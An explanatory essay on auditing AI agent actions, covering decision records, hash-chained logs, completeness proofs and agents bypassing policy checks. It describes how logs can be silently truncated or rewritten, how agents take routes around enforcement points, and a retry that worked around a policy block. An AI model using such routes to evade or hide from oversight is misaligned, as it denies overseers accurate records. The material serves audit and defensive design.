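# Establishing why an automated action was allowed: reading the logs and reproducing the decision

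## What it means to ask why an automated action was allowed

Auditing an automated decision means establishing what permitted an action after a computer system has taken it. The need arises when a program refuses someone a benefit or blocks a payment, and increasingly when an AI agent acts. An AI agent is a program, usually driven by a language model, that works by calling tools such as email, databases or payment services. An investigator can read the logs, the records of events that the system wrote as it ran, and infer what happened. Alternatively, the investigator can take the exact facts and rule that the system saved at the time, run the rule again and check whether it produces the same result.

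Suppose a customer-service agent refunds 450 dollars. Version 12 of the company's refund policy allows refunds up to 500 dollars if the order is under 30 days old and the customer has no fraud flag. The facts saved with the decision are an amount of 450 dollars, an order age of 21 days and a fraud flag set to false. Months later, the finance department asks why this refund went through.

### Three questions in one word

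The finance department may want to know which rule permitted the refund, and on which facts. Version 12 permitted it because 450 does not exceed 500, 21 is less than 30 and the flag was false. The department may instead want to know what led the agent to propose a refund, which could be a broken kettle, a sentence in the company's instructions to the model, or a message that a customer wrote to manipulate the model. Or it may want to know whether the company should permit such refunds, since 500 dollars could be too generous a limit for an unsupervised program.

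The people who write a policy decide which facts determine whether an action is allowed. Version 12 uses three facts, and the customer's story is not among them, so the verdict is the same whether the kettle was broken or never existed. If the company rewrote the policy to cover only damaged goods, the verdict would depend on the part of the story about damage.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, divide an audit slightly differently, into what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. One of their examples shows how much history can be missed by asking only whether an action was permitted. An agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both steps but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier email, that the agent retried with changed content, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps,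 an auditor cannot distinguish a clean run from a retry that worked around the policy. Similarly, version 12 permits a 450-dollar refund whether or not it follows a refused request for 900, because earlier attempts are not among its conditions. Whether they should be is a question about the merits of the policy, and the evidence for answering it is in the agent's history.

Establishing whether an action was permitted can also leave open what a person intended. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) constructs a case in which a firm's policy requires a person to approve a formal grant before the agent emails a document outside the firm. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's account, but the server that issues grants had no record of a grant covering that email. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy. Zhao adds that this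 would not show that the user did not intend to send it, or who is legally responsible.

Both audit methods are used first to establish which rule permitted the action, and on what facts. A company can write down the rule and the facts beforehand, so a third party has something definite to check. The company has no comparable document for how a language model works, and a record can't establish whether a 500-dollar limit is wise.

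### From proposal to payment

In a system built for such checks, the agent calls its refund tool with the order number and the amount. The enforcement point, a component in front of the payment service, holds the call and sends a request to another component, the decision point. The decision point checks the proposed refund against the policy and returns allow, deny or "ask a person". If it returns allow, the enforcement point releases the call and the payment service moves the money.

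The terms are older than AI agents. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0*, a 2024 draft of a language for writing access policies, defines the decision point as the entity that "evaluates applicable policy and renders an authorization decision", and the enforcement point as the entity that requests decisions and enforces them. The draft traces both definitions to RFC 3198, an internet standards document. In XACML the decision point can also return that no policy applied or that it could not determine a result. In either case, the enforcement point must still allow the action or stop it. If its programmers made "not applicable" mean "go ahead", an action can take effect even though no rule permitted it.

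*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardises the messages between the two components. A request must name a subject (who is acting), an action and a resource (what the action is aimed at), and may add context such as the time of day. The only required field in the response is a decision, which is either true or false. Reasons and instructions can go in an optional field. The format therefore has no separate value for "ask a person". A system could express it as a denial with further instructions, much as in one of the specification's examples, where a request is denied and stronger authentication is required.

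Each stage of this path can leave a record, and the records differ greatly in what they hold. An ordinary log line for the refund might look like this:

`14:32:07 refund issued order=7316 amount=450.00 USD status=ok`

A decision record, by contrast, preserves one verdict together with what went into it:

```
action:   refund 450 USD, order 7316
facts:    order age 21 days; fraud flag false
policy:   refunds, version 12
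verdict:  allow
```

If the log line is genuine, it establishes that a refund went out. It doesn't include the order's age, the fraud flag or the policy version, so a reader cannot tell whether the order was 21 days old or 41. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, write that logs usually record that a payment was executed without clearly linking it to the user's intent, to approvals or to delegation. Their working draft, which expired in November 2026, proposes richer records. Its sample record for an agent's action identifies the agent, the user it acted for, the operation, the chain of delegation, and the scope and expiry of the agent's permission.

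Such a record of the refund would show that the agent had permission to issue refunds, but not the amount, the order age or the flag. The draft calls its field names placeholders, so this gap is only in an example, and an implementer could fill it. But Zhao found a similar gap in another internet draft, on the identity of AI agents. Its minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient, so a refund record could meet the minimum with "issue refund" and omit "450 dollars".

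Nian and colleagues state the point about missing fields as a proposition. If a policy requires a certain field, and none of the recorded steps that could bear on the policy contains it, then the policy is undecidable from the record, however many other events the system logged. This is a little too strong for a rule whose conditions must all hold, like version 12. A log line showing a refund of 600 dollars would establish a violation even without the order age, since one failed condition is enough. But the auditor needs all three facts to establish that a refund complied, which is usually what someone asking why an action was allowed has to show.

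### The two arguments

Set out as an argument, reading the logs rests on four premises:

1. Nobody has altered the record since the system wrote it.
2. Nothing relevant is missing from the record.
3. The record holds the facts on which the policy turns.
4. The reader draws the right conclusion from it.

Therefore version 12, on those facts, permitted the refund.

The bare log line leaves out necessary facts, but a patient reader can often find them elsewhere. The order system may have logged the purchase, the fraud team's system may show when staff set or cleared flags, and a deployment log may show when version 12 came into force. Each added record supplies facts but makes the explanation depend more on the other premises. If the deployment log lacks an entry for an emergency return to version 11, the reader will apply the wrong rule without realizing it. The reader also has to know whether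 the program counted an order's age from purchase, dispatch or delivery, since that could decide whether a refund near the 30-day limit was allowed. Fingerprints that chain the log entries together can expose later edits, but they cannot reveal an event that the system never recorded.

Reproduction needs five premises:

1. The saved inputs are all that the decision used.
2. Those inputs were true.
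3. The rule in the rerun is the rule that was in force.
4. The rule is deterministic: the same inputs always give the same output.
5. The action that the system carried out is the one it had decided on.

Therefore version 12 permitted this refund, and the refund met its conditions.

Rerunning the decision means the reader doesn't have to judge how the rule applies, because the program applies it, using the same method of counting days as before. But someone must have saved the right data in advance, and how hard that is depends on the system's design. Gazitt and colleagues note that many authorization systems keep no state of their own and rely on the enforcement point to pass in every relevant attribute. In those systems, a copy of the request captures nearly everything apart from the policy. OASIS, however, provides for separate sources of attribute values, which a component consults to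 fill out the request. If the order's age travels with the request but the fraud flag comes from one of those sources, a copy of the original request will omit a fact that the verdict depended on.

Time is an input too. Suppose the saved record holds the order date, and the program calculates the order's age from the clock. If someone reruns the decision two weeks later, the order is 35 days old and version 12 refuses the refund. The rule has not changed and is deterministic for a given age, but the saved record omits the time of the original decision, which the program also used.

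"The rule that was in force" includes the text of the three conditions, any other rules in the policy, and the way their results are combined. XACML policies contain several rules and an algorithm for combining their results. Under "deny-overrides", one denial is enough to refuse the action, and under "permit-overrides", one permission is enough to allow it. Suppose the company also has a rule denying refunds on gift cards, and order 7316 was for a gift card. With the same two rules and the same facts, the refund would be refused under "deny-overrides" and allowed under "permit-overrides". A version number is therefore useful only if it identifies both the full set of rules and the combining algorithm.

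Unlike the other premises, the premise that the inputs were true matters only for showing that the action complied with policy, not for explaining why the software allowed it. If the order was actually 41 days old but a faulty database supplied 21, a rerun on the saved facts returns "allow" and correctly explains why the decision point let the refund through, even though the refund violated the company's policy. That explanation may be enough for someone investigating the software, but a finance department that wants to know whether the company owed the money also needs the order's true age.

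Tampering is also a danger for reproduction, though it does not appear in the list for it, because saved inputs are themselves a record. Suppose the decision point refused a refund on a 41-day-old order and the money went out anyway. An insider could change the saved age to 21 and the saved verdict to allow, and the altered record would then reproduce perfectly. The premise that these are the inputs the decision used therefore includes the log reader's premise that nobody has altered the record.

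Linking the verdict to the effect requires evidence from outside the decision point. Zhao's constructed case includes a successful example. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user approved an email to a named recipient, with the attachment identified by its hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. At 10:02:15 the mail gateway recorded delivery to that recipient, with a matching hash that it had computed itself. For the refund, the equivalent evidence would be the payment service's own record of 450 dollars paid to the customer of order 7316. If that record showed 4,500 dollars, the approval for 450 would not explain the payment.

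### Inspection and reperformance

Financial auditors have long had names for the two methods, inspection and reperformance. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish regulator's version of the international standard on audit evidence, defines inspection as examining records or documents, or physically examining an asset. Its example of inspection as a test of controls is looking through records "for evidence of authorization", which is nearly the same as the log reader's task. Reperformance is the auditor's "independent execution of procedures or controls" that the company originally performed as part of its internal control. It is separate from recalculation, which checks only the arithmetic. In August, the board that issues the international standards proposed revising ISA 500 in *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* (IAASB, 2026). The revision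 is not yet final, and comments are open until 15 December.

Independence is the hardest part of that definition to meet. When an auditor presses a replay button in the company's own software, the company is performing its control a second time. To reperform it, the auditor would have to run the rule in an environment that the company does not control.

Reperformance gives an auditor direct evidence of only part of what happened. IAASA's standard ranks evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly or by inference, but warns that such generalisations have important exceptions, so reperformance should be treated with caution. An auditor who reruns version 12 today observes directly what the rule does with 450, 21 and false, but must still infer from saved records that the decision point applied this rule to these values on the day of the refund. The rerun strengthens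 one step of the argument, while the other steps remain only as reliable as the records that support them. The standard also requires an auditor who relies on information produced by the company, such as saved inputs, to evaluate whether it is reliable enough, which includes obtaining evidence of its accuracy and completeness where necessary.

*ISA 315 (Revised 2019)*, the standard on identifying risks of misstatement, distinguishes completeness from occurrence and accuracy. Completeness means that the company recorded every transaction and event that it should have recorded. Occurrence means that the recorded transactions and events happened and belong to the company. Accuracy means that the amounts and other data in the entries are right. A refund log can satisfy occurrence but not completeness if all its entries describe real payments but a dozen other payments have no entry.

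Testing occurrence and testing completeness require searches in opposite directions. IAASA gives the example of money that a company owes its suppliers. To find out whether the books overstate the debt, an auditor can test the debts recorded in them. To find out whether the books understate it, the auditor looks at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements rather than the recorded debts. For refunds, an auditor tests occurrence by checking the log's entries against the payment service's records, and completeness by checking that each payout on the payment service's list appears in the log. An auditor who reproduces every saved decision without a mismatch still learns nothing about refunds for which the company saved no decision.

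IAASA notes that some electronic evidence may also become irretrievable after a certain period if files change and no backups exist, so an auditor may have to ask a company to retain it or do the work while it is still available. The fraud flag in the refund case is a live field in a customer database. If the fraud team changes it from false to true next week, the earlier value will survive only if someone saved it.

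## Whether a log is unaltered and whether it is complete

Saving the fraud flag with each decision helps an auditor only if nobody can change the saved copy without detection and the system saved one for every refund. Engineers have had good methods of detecting changes since at least the 1990s. Missing records are harder to detect because the auditor has no entry to examine.

### How a hash chain works

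A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common choice, the fingerprint is 256 bits long. Changing one digit of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, the logging program computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \parallel e_i)$$

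Here $e_i$ is the text of an entry, $h_i$ is its fingerprint, and the two bars join two pieces of text end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, $h_0$. Three refunds might produce this log (the fingerprints are invented and shortened):

```
e1   refund 120 USD, order 7290, allow    h1 = 5b1e
e2   refund 450 USD, order 7316, allow    h2 = c07a
e3   refund  80 USD, order 7341, allow    h3 = 91d4
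```

To check the log, an auditor recomputes $h_1$ from $h_0$ and $e_1$, then $h_2$ from $h_1$ and $e_2$, and so on, comparing each result with the stored value. If an insider has changed 450 to 350 in $e_2$, the auditor's result for $h_2$ doesn't match the stored value, c07a. If the insider has also replaced c07a with the fingerprint of the altered entry, the mismatch moves to $h_3$, because the program computed 91d4 from the old $h_2$. To hide the edit, the insider has to recompute every fingerprint from the altered entry to the end of the log. A computer can do that for a short log in a fraction of a second, and the rewritten chain passes the check.

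Deleting the newest entry is even easier. Without $e_3$ and $h_3$, the log is a chain of two entries whose fingerprints all match. Cryptographers call this a truncation attack, but a crash can have the same effect.

Someone outside the company who holds a copy of 91d4 can detect both changes, because the rewritten chain ends in a different value and the shortened one ends in c07a. A fingerprint that the company hands over or publishes for this purpose is a commitment, which binds the company to the three entries without revealing them. It does not cover a refund that the company pays a minute later, so the outsider needs a new fingerprint at regular intervals.

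A digital signature adds a secret key, and an intruder who lacks it can rewrite the chain but cannot sign the new version. A company that signs its own log has the key, so the signature protects the company against intruders much better than it protects a customer or regulator against the company. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard for agents' logs, links the records with SHA-256 and makes signatures optional.

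Handing an outsider the whole log to check a single refund would be slow and expose other customers' data. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the resulting fingerprints in pairs, until only one fingerprint, the root, is left. To prove that a refund is among 1,024 entries, the company needs to supply only ten other fingerprints. A checkpoint is a signed root covering a stretch of the log. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that creates checkpoints periodically and found that up to several hundred recent entries at a time had no checkpoint yet. Anyone who controlled the database could have deleted those entries without leaving a trace.

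*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) publishes its checkpoints on a public blockchain, so two organisations in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust with the fingerprints. Each published value combines the newest Merkle root with the previous published value, so the removal of a whole batch can be detected. In tests on synthetic agent activity, the full system caught every edit, deletion and reordering, and publishing cost 2.30 dollars per 100,000 events. If an intruder takes over the machine, the system cannot guarantee that new entries are true. It guarantees the integrity of recorded events, "not that all events reach the recorder", and the paper states explicitly that completeness is not a goal.

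### Why a company's own log cannot prove its completeness

Zhao proves that no amount of chaining and signing can close this gap. The proof concerns claims about many actions, such as "every refund in March met version 12". To be auditable, such a claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

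In Zhao's model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. This party writes its own records and may leave actions out, but it never records an action it did not take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter those records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including all the records produced in it. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only in worlds where the claim is true and "contradicted" only in worlds where the claim is false.

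The central lemma concerns two worlds with identical logs. In the first, the agent made two refunds, both within policy, and logged both. In the second, it also made a third, for 900 dollars, and did not log it. A rule that uses only this log must return the same verdict in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

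Suppose the claim is true in some world, and a second world differs only in that the agent also takes one forbidden action and omits it from its log. If no independent record changes, the lemma applies, and its corollary is that a sound rule that reads only the audited party's records can never return "supported". A further corollary extends this to signatures, hash chains and even checkpoints held by an outsider, as long as they cover only entries that the audited party submitted. The missing 900-dollar refund was never in the chain, so its absence breaks no link. Zhao cites a preprint, *Hearsay*, in which a hash chain over an agent program's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications.

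According to Shaw, a November revision of Sharif's draft adds signed statements of completeness. If a statement turns out to be false, the customer can hold the signer responsible. But a company that had left the 900-dollar refund out of its log could sign the same statement as an honest company, so an auditor cannot tell from the statement whether the log is complete.

The mathematics is simple, and the result depends mostly on the model's assumptions. The model requires certainty, whereas financial auditors work with samples and tolerate small errors, an approach Zhao deliberately leaves aside. An auditor who found that the company's bank balance matched its refund log to the cent could reasonably doubt that a 900-dollar payout was missing. But the agent's team did not write the bank balance, so this auditor is already using the kind of outside record that the corollary points to.

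The model also makes the favorable assumption that independent writers keep accurate records. In Zhao's worked case, the mail gateway and the authorization server belong to the same firm as the agent. That firm's managers may be satisfied that both are separate from the agent's team, but an outside customer has to trust all three departments.

### One claim in five states of evidence

In that case, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao narrows this to the auditable claim that, in March 2026, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm complied with version 3 of policy P-7. A person must approve a grant beforehand. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and it may cover several documents for the same recipient. Three logs are relevant to the claim: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants,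 and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

In State A, the auditor has only the system's configuration. It shows that the agent may email any address and that someone set up an approval step. The auditor cannot determine whether the claim is true, because the configuration does not record what the agent sent.

State B adds the email whose grant, recipient and attachment matched across the logs. That email met the policy, but the claim covers all of March, so the auditor would still have to match every other delivery that month.

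State C is the email described earlier that had a confirmation in the chat interface but no grant. The gateway recorded its delivery to a press address on 6 March. If the server's log is complete for the period when someone could have issued the grant, this email is enough to contradict the claim about March.

In State D that condition fails. The agent's log names no grant for another email, and the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour while moving its storage. The auditor again finds no grant, but cannot tell whether nobody issued one or the firm lost the record. Zhao's verdict for the email is "undecidable", and reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

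In State E, the agent's log is hash-chained and signed, and it passes verification. It contains three emails, but the gateway's log contains four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but the auditor cannot call it a violation by the agent without knowing who sent it. The auditor could have determined that if the gateway had also recorded which program connected to it.

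Refuting a claim of this kind takes much less evidence than supporting it, as the states show. One authenticated exception refutes it, while support requires records that would have revealed any exception, written by someone other than the audited party. Comparing States C and D shows that refutation also requires a complete log when the violation consists of something missing. The 600-dollar refund in the earlier example doesn't require one, because the amount alone violates version 12.

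Zhao therefore recommends that companies name a second writer for every class of consequential action. This is a party outside the audited system's control that keeps its own record of the same actions. For refunds, the payment service is the obvious choice. The company would regularly check each record against the other, and the second writer would keep only the fields needed for that comparison. Kuehlewind and Birkholz similarly propose that audit records come from several parties. Even a second writer supports a claim only if every relevant action has to pass through it.

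### Actions that bypass the decision point

An agent that can run programs on a computer usually has several ways to do something. It can call a tool through a gateway that checks the call, but it may also be able to write a file, start another program or open a network connection directly. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 such routes and eight ways of placing controls along them, then measure coverage, the share of actions that a control evaluates.

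Toyoda and colleagues ran a fixed set of 15 actions through real agent software and compared the control's decision records with those of a sensor in the operating system's kernel. The sensor observes file and network operations whichever route the agent takes. They treat the control's records as claims to check against this second set of records.

One arrangement combined a gateway with the agent software's own permission checks. All seven tool calls passed through a control, but the other eight actions took effect without being checked against any policy. In the researchers' analysis, five of the 15 routes bypass every combination of controls placed above the kernel.

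A control inside the kernel evaluated seven of the eight actions that the other arrangement had missed, but none of the seven tool calls. Together, the two would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. However, a kernel control works with file names and network addresses rather than the content of messages. It could detect that the agent had connected to the payment service, but not that the agent had asked for 450 dollars on a 21-day-old order, so it could not apply version 12.

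The researchers chose the actions and replayed them without a language model, so eight out of 15 does not measure how often agents escape their controls. They tested only four of the 15 routes and drew their conclusions about the other 11 from analysing the designs. A control may also give the wrong verdict on an action that passes through it, which they did not measure.

If the refund agent's computer holds the password for the payment service, the agent could request a refund directly, without going through the enforcement point. The decision point would have no record of the request, so there would be no log entry to read and no saved inputs to rerun. The company can prevent this by giving the password only to the enforcement point, and can check that the prevention is working by looking for payouts that have no matching decision.

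### Decisions lost in a crash

Even when every refund goes through the decision point, a record can disappear because a machine fails. In Shaw's example, the decision point allows a 450-dollar refund and the agent pays it. A moment later, the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. After the restart, the chain passes verification because it is shorter but otherwise intact.

Shaw tested a decision point built to prevent this, part of a product called Oathpost. The decision point writes each decision into a hash chain in a database and waits for the database to confirm the write before answering the agent. If it cannot write the record, it returns an error instead of a verdict. Shaw did 70 runs of 75 seconds each, five for each of 13 kinds of fault and five with no fault. The faults included killing or freezing the database, cutting the network to it, filling its storage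 and killing the decision point itself. Most faults lasted 20 seconds.

Shaw's checking program kept its own list of requests and answers, each with a unique identifier, and compared that list with the chain after every run. Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, 29,166 received an error and 1,668 received no answer. Every decision that a client received appeared in the chain exactly once, every record matched a request, and all 70 chains passed verification.

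A checker may find nothing wrong because it can't detect problems, so Shaw repeated the database crash with a weaker setting that confirms a write before the data is safely on disk. Across five runs, the chain lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. All five chains still passed verification, so an auditor with only the chain would have had no reason to suspect a loss. Comparing the chain with the clients' own list showed which decisions were missing.

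The main experiment also produced many mismatches in the other direction. The chain held decisions for 287 requests whose senders never received an answer. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6 percent of the total, arrived more than two seconds after the request, when Oathpost's own client software would already have given up. If that software is set to refuse actions when it gets no answer, the chain then contains an "allow" for an action that never ran. Because the chain records decisions rather than executions, an auditor who adds up the allowed refunds may count some that the company never paid.

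The guarantee slows the server. At low load, writing the record took about 45 percent of the server's time per decision. When 99 of every 100 answers had to arrive within half a second, one customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second, ranging from 19.4 to 63.9 across repetitions. This maximum rate applies to each organisation separately, because the entries in one chain have to be written one after another. Delaying traffic to the database by 50 milliseconds in each direction cut the rate to about one decision per second. The weaker setting that lost decisions raised the median only from 58.5 to 59.6, because most of the time went into exchanges with the database and preparing the entry rather than waiting for the disk.

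All of these tests ran on one laptop that was also in ordinary use. The faults were benign, with no power cuts and no malicious administrator. Shaw built both the product and the checker. The weakened setting tested whether the checker could find missing decisions, but not whether it could find duplicates or records without a request. Zero losses in five runs per fault does not put a firm limit on how often losses would occur, because the risk is concentrated in the fraction of a second around each failure. These doubts apply less to the seven lost decisions, since one is enough to show that a chain can pass verification with its newest entries missing.

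### Refusing to act or acting without a record

When the recorder fails, a system has to either stop acting (fail-closed) or carry on without records (fail-open). HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, part of the documentation for the password store Vault, describes a fail-closed design in which Vault does not respond to a request if none of its enabled audit devices can record it. HashiCorp's reason is that "ignoring auditing failures opens an avenue for attack". If Vault kept answering, an intruder could disable the recorder and then read passwords without leaving a record.

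Open Policy Agent, a program that many companies use as a decision point, returns each decision before it uploads the record. According to *Decision Logs*, it collects records in a buffer and uploads them periodically to save memory and network capacity. Because the program may produce records faster than the receiving service can handle them, operators can also cap how many it buffers per second, and it drops any records above the cap. But load is highest during an incident or an attack, when an auditor is most likely to need the records later. An attacker who can flood the decision point may also be able to keep the record of a particular decision out of the log.

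Operators may also leave decisions out of the log on purpose. One example in the documentation drops the record of every request to a certain rule that returned "true". This saves space and may suit a company that cares only about refusals, but it removes the records that explain why an action was allowed.

Other designs fall in between. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, can write audit events to a file or send them to an external service. By default, it sends events to the service in batches without delaying requests, according to a copy of its source code published by NetApp. Operators can choose a mode that makes requests wait for the record, or a strict version of it in which a request fails if the system cannot record its arrival. Styra's *Decision Logs Configuration* describes a commercial edition of Open Policy Agent that slows callers when its memory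 buffer is full.

The argument for failing open is that it keeps systems available. A fault in the logging service should not stop a hospital's software, and someone who can break a fail-closed recorder can shut down everything that depends on it. The danger is that records can be lost without any warning, as Shaw reports happened in production with the first audit queue of a gateway for language models. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that a system may answer before its evidence is safely on disk only if it discloses this. According to figures Shaw quotes, Beshane's prototype handled about 27,000 requests per second with buffered records and 242 when it secured each record before answering.

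Oathpost lets a company choose, for each agent role, whether actions fail open or fail closed. By default they fail open, which means the action goes ahead without a decision and the client software saves a marker recording this, so an auditor can at least see where the gap is. In a test with 17,810 calls through the client software, no call in a fail-closed role ran without a recorded "allow", and every call in a fail-open role left a decision or a marker. When the company's memory cache crashed, 65 calls left both, because the client had stopped waiting for a decision that the server later recorded.

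For refunds, failing closed is probably the better choice, since a customer can wait a few minutes for 450 dollars, but the company may never be able to explain an unrecorded payout. A company that prefers to fail open can still find out afterwards which records it lost. When logging is on, Open Policy Agent includes a unique identifier with each decision, so an enforcement point that keeps those identifiers can compare them with the uploaded log and list the missing decisions.

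## What a reader can and cannot infer from a log

A company can compare identifiers to find out which decisions are missing from its log. But even a complete, unaltered log may not contain enough information to establish why an action was allowed. For example, a reader may be able to tell that the system refunded 450 dollars on order 7316, but not that version 12 allowed the refund because the order was recent enough.

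### One missing field

Nian and colleagues prove that a missing field makes a policy undecidable, but only for structural policies, which are rules that a program can check mechanically. An example is a rule that a certain tool needs a user's prior approval. A required field can come from the record of any relevant step, so a rule about approval can use the record of the approval as well as that of the action. The proof takes only a few lines because they define a policy as decidable only when the records supply every field it needs.

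The result matters most to whoever designs the log. Suppose the refund log holds the order number, the amount and the fraud flag, but not the order's age. An auditor with 10,000 of these entries cannot show that a single refund met version 12 of the rule, which depends on order age, and more entries in the same format would not help. The same problem affects any other rule that depends on order age, such as one that requires a manager's approval after 14 days or deducts a fee after 20. Adding order age to the log removes this obstacle only for future refunds.

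Nian and colleagues measure missing entries and missing fields separately, because a log can do well on one and badly on the other. The first measure is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and the second is the average share of necessary fields that each entry retains. If a log has a line for every refund but each line reads only "refund issued", it scores 100 percent on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

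Sometimes the auditor can find the missing field in another system, such as the order database. If the field left no trace, later analysis cannot recover it. Nian and colleagues tested a way to identify which agent wrote what when logs are gone. While each agent generates text, the software slightly shifts its word choice in a pattern tied to a secret key. Someone with the keys can later look for these patterns in the finished document.

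In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. The passages it identified overlapped the true ones by 81 to 84 percent, and its reconstruction of the order in which agents followed one another scored 0.91 to 0.95 on a similarity scale. In a separate test with every agent identifier removed, agent-level attribution was only 21.5 to 24.5 percent, though the baseline methods reached at most 4.2 percent. The researchers tested their own method, and they tested it against accidental damage, such as redaction, rather than against someone trying to destroy the signal.

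For the refund, this might show which of the company's agents wrote the proposal, if the company had embedded the signals beforehand. It would not show how old the order was, and Nian and colleagues state that this kind of recovery cannot check policies.

### Checking as much of a policy as the log allows

An incomplete log can still settle part of a policy. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, describe an algorithm called reduce that treats each elementary condition as true, false or unknown. It settles the conditions it can and returns the rest as a "residual policy". Applied to version 12 and a log without order ages, it would give these results:

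| Order | Amount | Fraud flag | What remains of version 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7316 | 450 USD | false | Was the order under 30 days old? |
| 7352 | 600 USD | false | Nothing: the refund broke the policy |
| 7368 | 80 USD | true | Nothing: the refund broke the policy |

The algorithm decides both violations without the order's age, although they would be undecidable under Nian and colleagues' definition. For order 7316, it returns one question for the auditor to look up in the order database. With the date from the database, the auditor can rerun the algorithm on that question alone.

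Garg and colleagues prove that each run of their algorithm finishes, that the residual policy contains only conditions that could not be decided from the log, and that it is equivalent to the original policy whatever further information arrives. Rules about "every message" are the difficult part of the proof, because there are infinitely many possible messages. Garg and colleagues require each such rule to start with a restriction that can be checked against the log, such as "if the hospital sent this message". The algorithm then examines only the matching messages and keeps a clause in the residual policy for any that turn up later.

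The method was developed for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health information, where logs can be incomplete for several reasons. The law lets a hospital disclose information about a patient who has died to the police if it believes the death was suspicious, but a program cannot tell from a log whether the hospital believed this. If a request came on day 3 and a rule allows 30 days for a reply, a log read on day 7 may not yet show whether the hospital complied. Another site may hold the necessary record, or nobody may know whether an earlier event took place.

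Garg and colleagues estimate that a program could settle every condition in 17 of HIPAA's 84 disclosure clauses and at least 80 percent of the conditions in 24 more. People would have to settle a larger share of the conditions in the other 43. The later conference paper, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), reports an implementation fast enough for practical use, though it was tested on simulated logs rather than a hospital's.

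The method assumes the log entries are true. New information can change an unknown condition to true or false, but it can never reverse a condition the log has already settled. If the log contains the wrong amount for a refund, the algorithm will settle that condition wrongly and won't return to it. The auditor also has to decide how to treat missing entries. A missing approval counts as "false" only if the log would certainly have contained it, and otherwise it is unknown. This was the difference between States C and D in Zhao's example.

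### Inferring a reason from other records

Some logs are not designed to record why an action was taken. At the University of Michigan Health System, staff opened or updated patients' records about 4.5 million times in one week. The access log recorded the time, the employee, the patient and a code for what the employee did, but no reason. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) looked for the reasons in the rest of the hospital's database.

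The paper defines an explanation as a chain of database entries that leads from the patient to the employee. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, this explains why he opened her record. An appointment with another doctor would not explain his access unless another entry connected the two doctors, such as one showing that they work in the same department. A general pattern like "the patient had an appointment with this employee" is called an explanation template, and a computer can apply it to millions of accesses.

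Four simple templates explained about 90 percent of the accesses: an appointment, a visit, a document the doctor had written, or an earlier access by the same person. Most of these were repeat accesses. The other three templates together explained only 11 percent of the cases in which an employee opened a patient's record for the first time. Nurses accounted for much of the gap, because the hospital booked appointments under the doctor's name and had no record of which nurses worked with which doctors.

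Fabbri and LeFevre inferred those working relationships from the log itself by grouping employees who tended to open the same patients' records over six days. With the groups added, the templates explained over 94 percent of accesses on the seventh day. The log averaged about 640,000 accesses a day, so even 6 percent unexplained would leave more than 38,000 to investigate.

A looser template always explains more accesses, so the researchers also tested how often their explanations were spurious. They mixed the real log with an equal number of invented accesses, each pairing a random employee with a random patient. With fairly broad groups, more than 90 percent of the first accesses that the templates explained were real. When the researchers added laboratory, medication and radiology records, this figure fell from about 93 to 66 percent for groups of the same breadth. Treating the whole hospital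 as one group explained 81 percent of first accesses on the seventh day, but it also meant that a patient's appointment would explain any employee's access to that patient's record.

Random pairs are also easier to reject than real snooping. A nurse who opens a neighbor's record out of curiosity may well work with a doctor the neighbor has seen, in which case the templates would explain the access. If the nurse looks again the next day, the first look counts as an explanation for the second.

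An explanation inferred from a log gives a plausible reason for an action but does not prove that anyone had authority to take it. Fabbri and LeFevre considered using the hospital's access rules as explanations but rejected the idea. Hospitals let many more people open a record than have a reason to, because staff move between departments and a wrongly refused request could harm a patient. A reader therefore can't reliably infer a reason from permission, or permission from a reason.

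Suppose the log shows that a customer wrote about a broken kettle two minutes before the refund. The broken kettle probably explains why the agent acted, but it doesn't establish that the refund was allowed. Version 12 doesn't mention kettles, and the order could have been 41 days old. If the log includes the model's written reasons, they have the same limitation, and they may not be its real reasons.

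The lack of an explanation does little to show that an access was improper. In the Michigan data, one of the departments with the most unexplained accesses was a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines all over the hospital. The data did not include why each nurse had treated each patient.

### How well readers judge an agent's record

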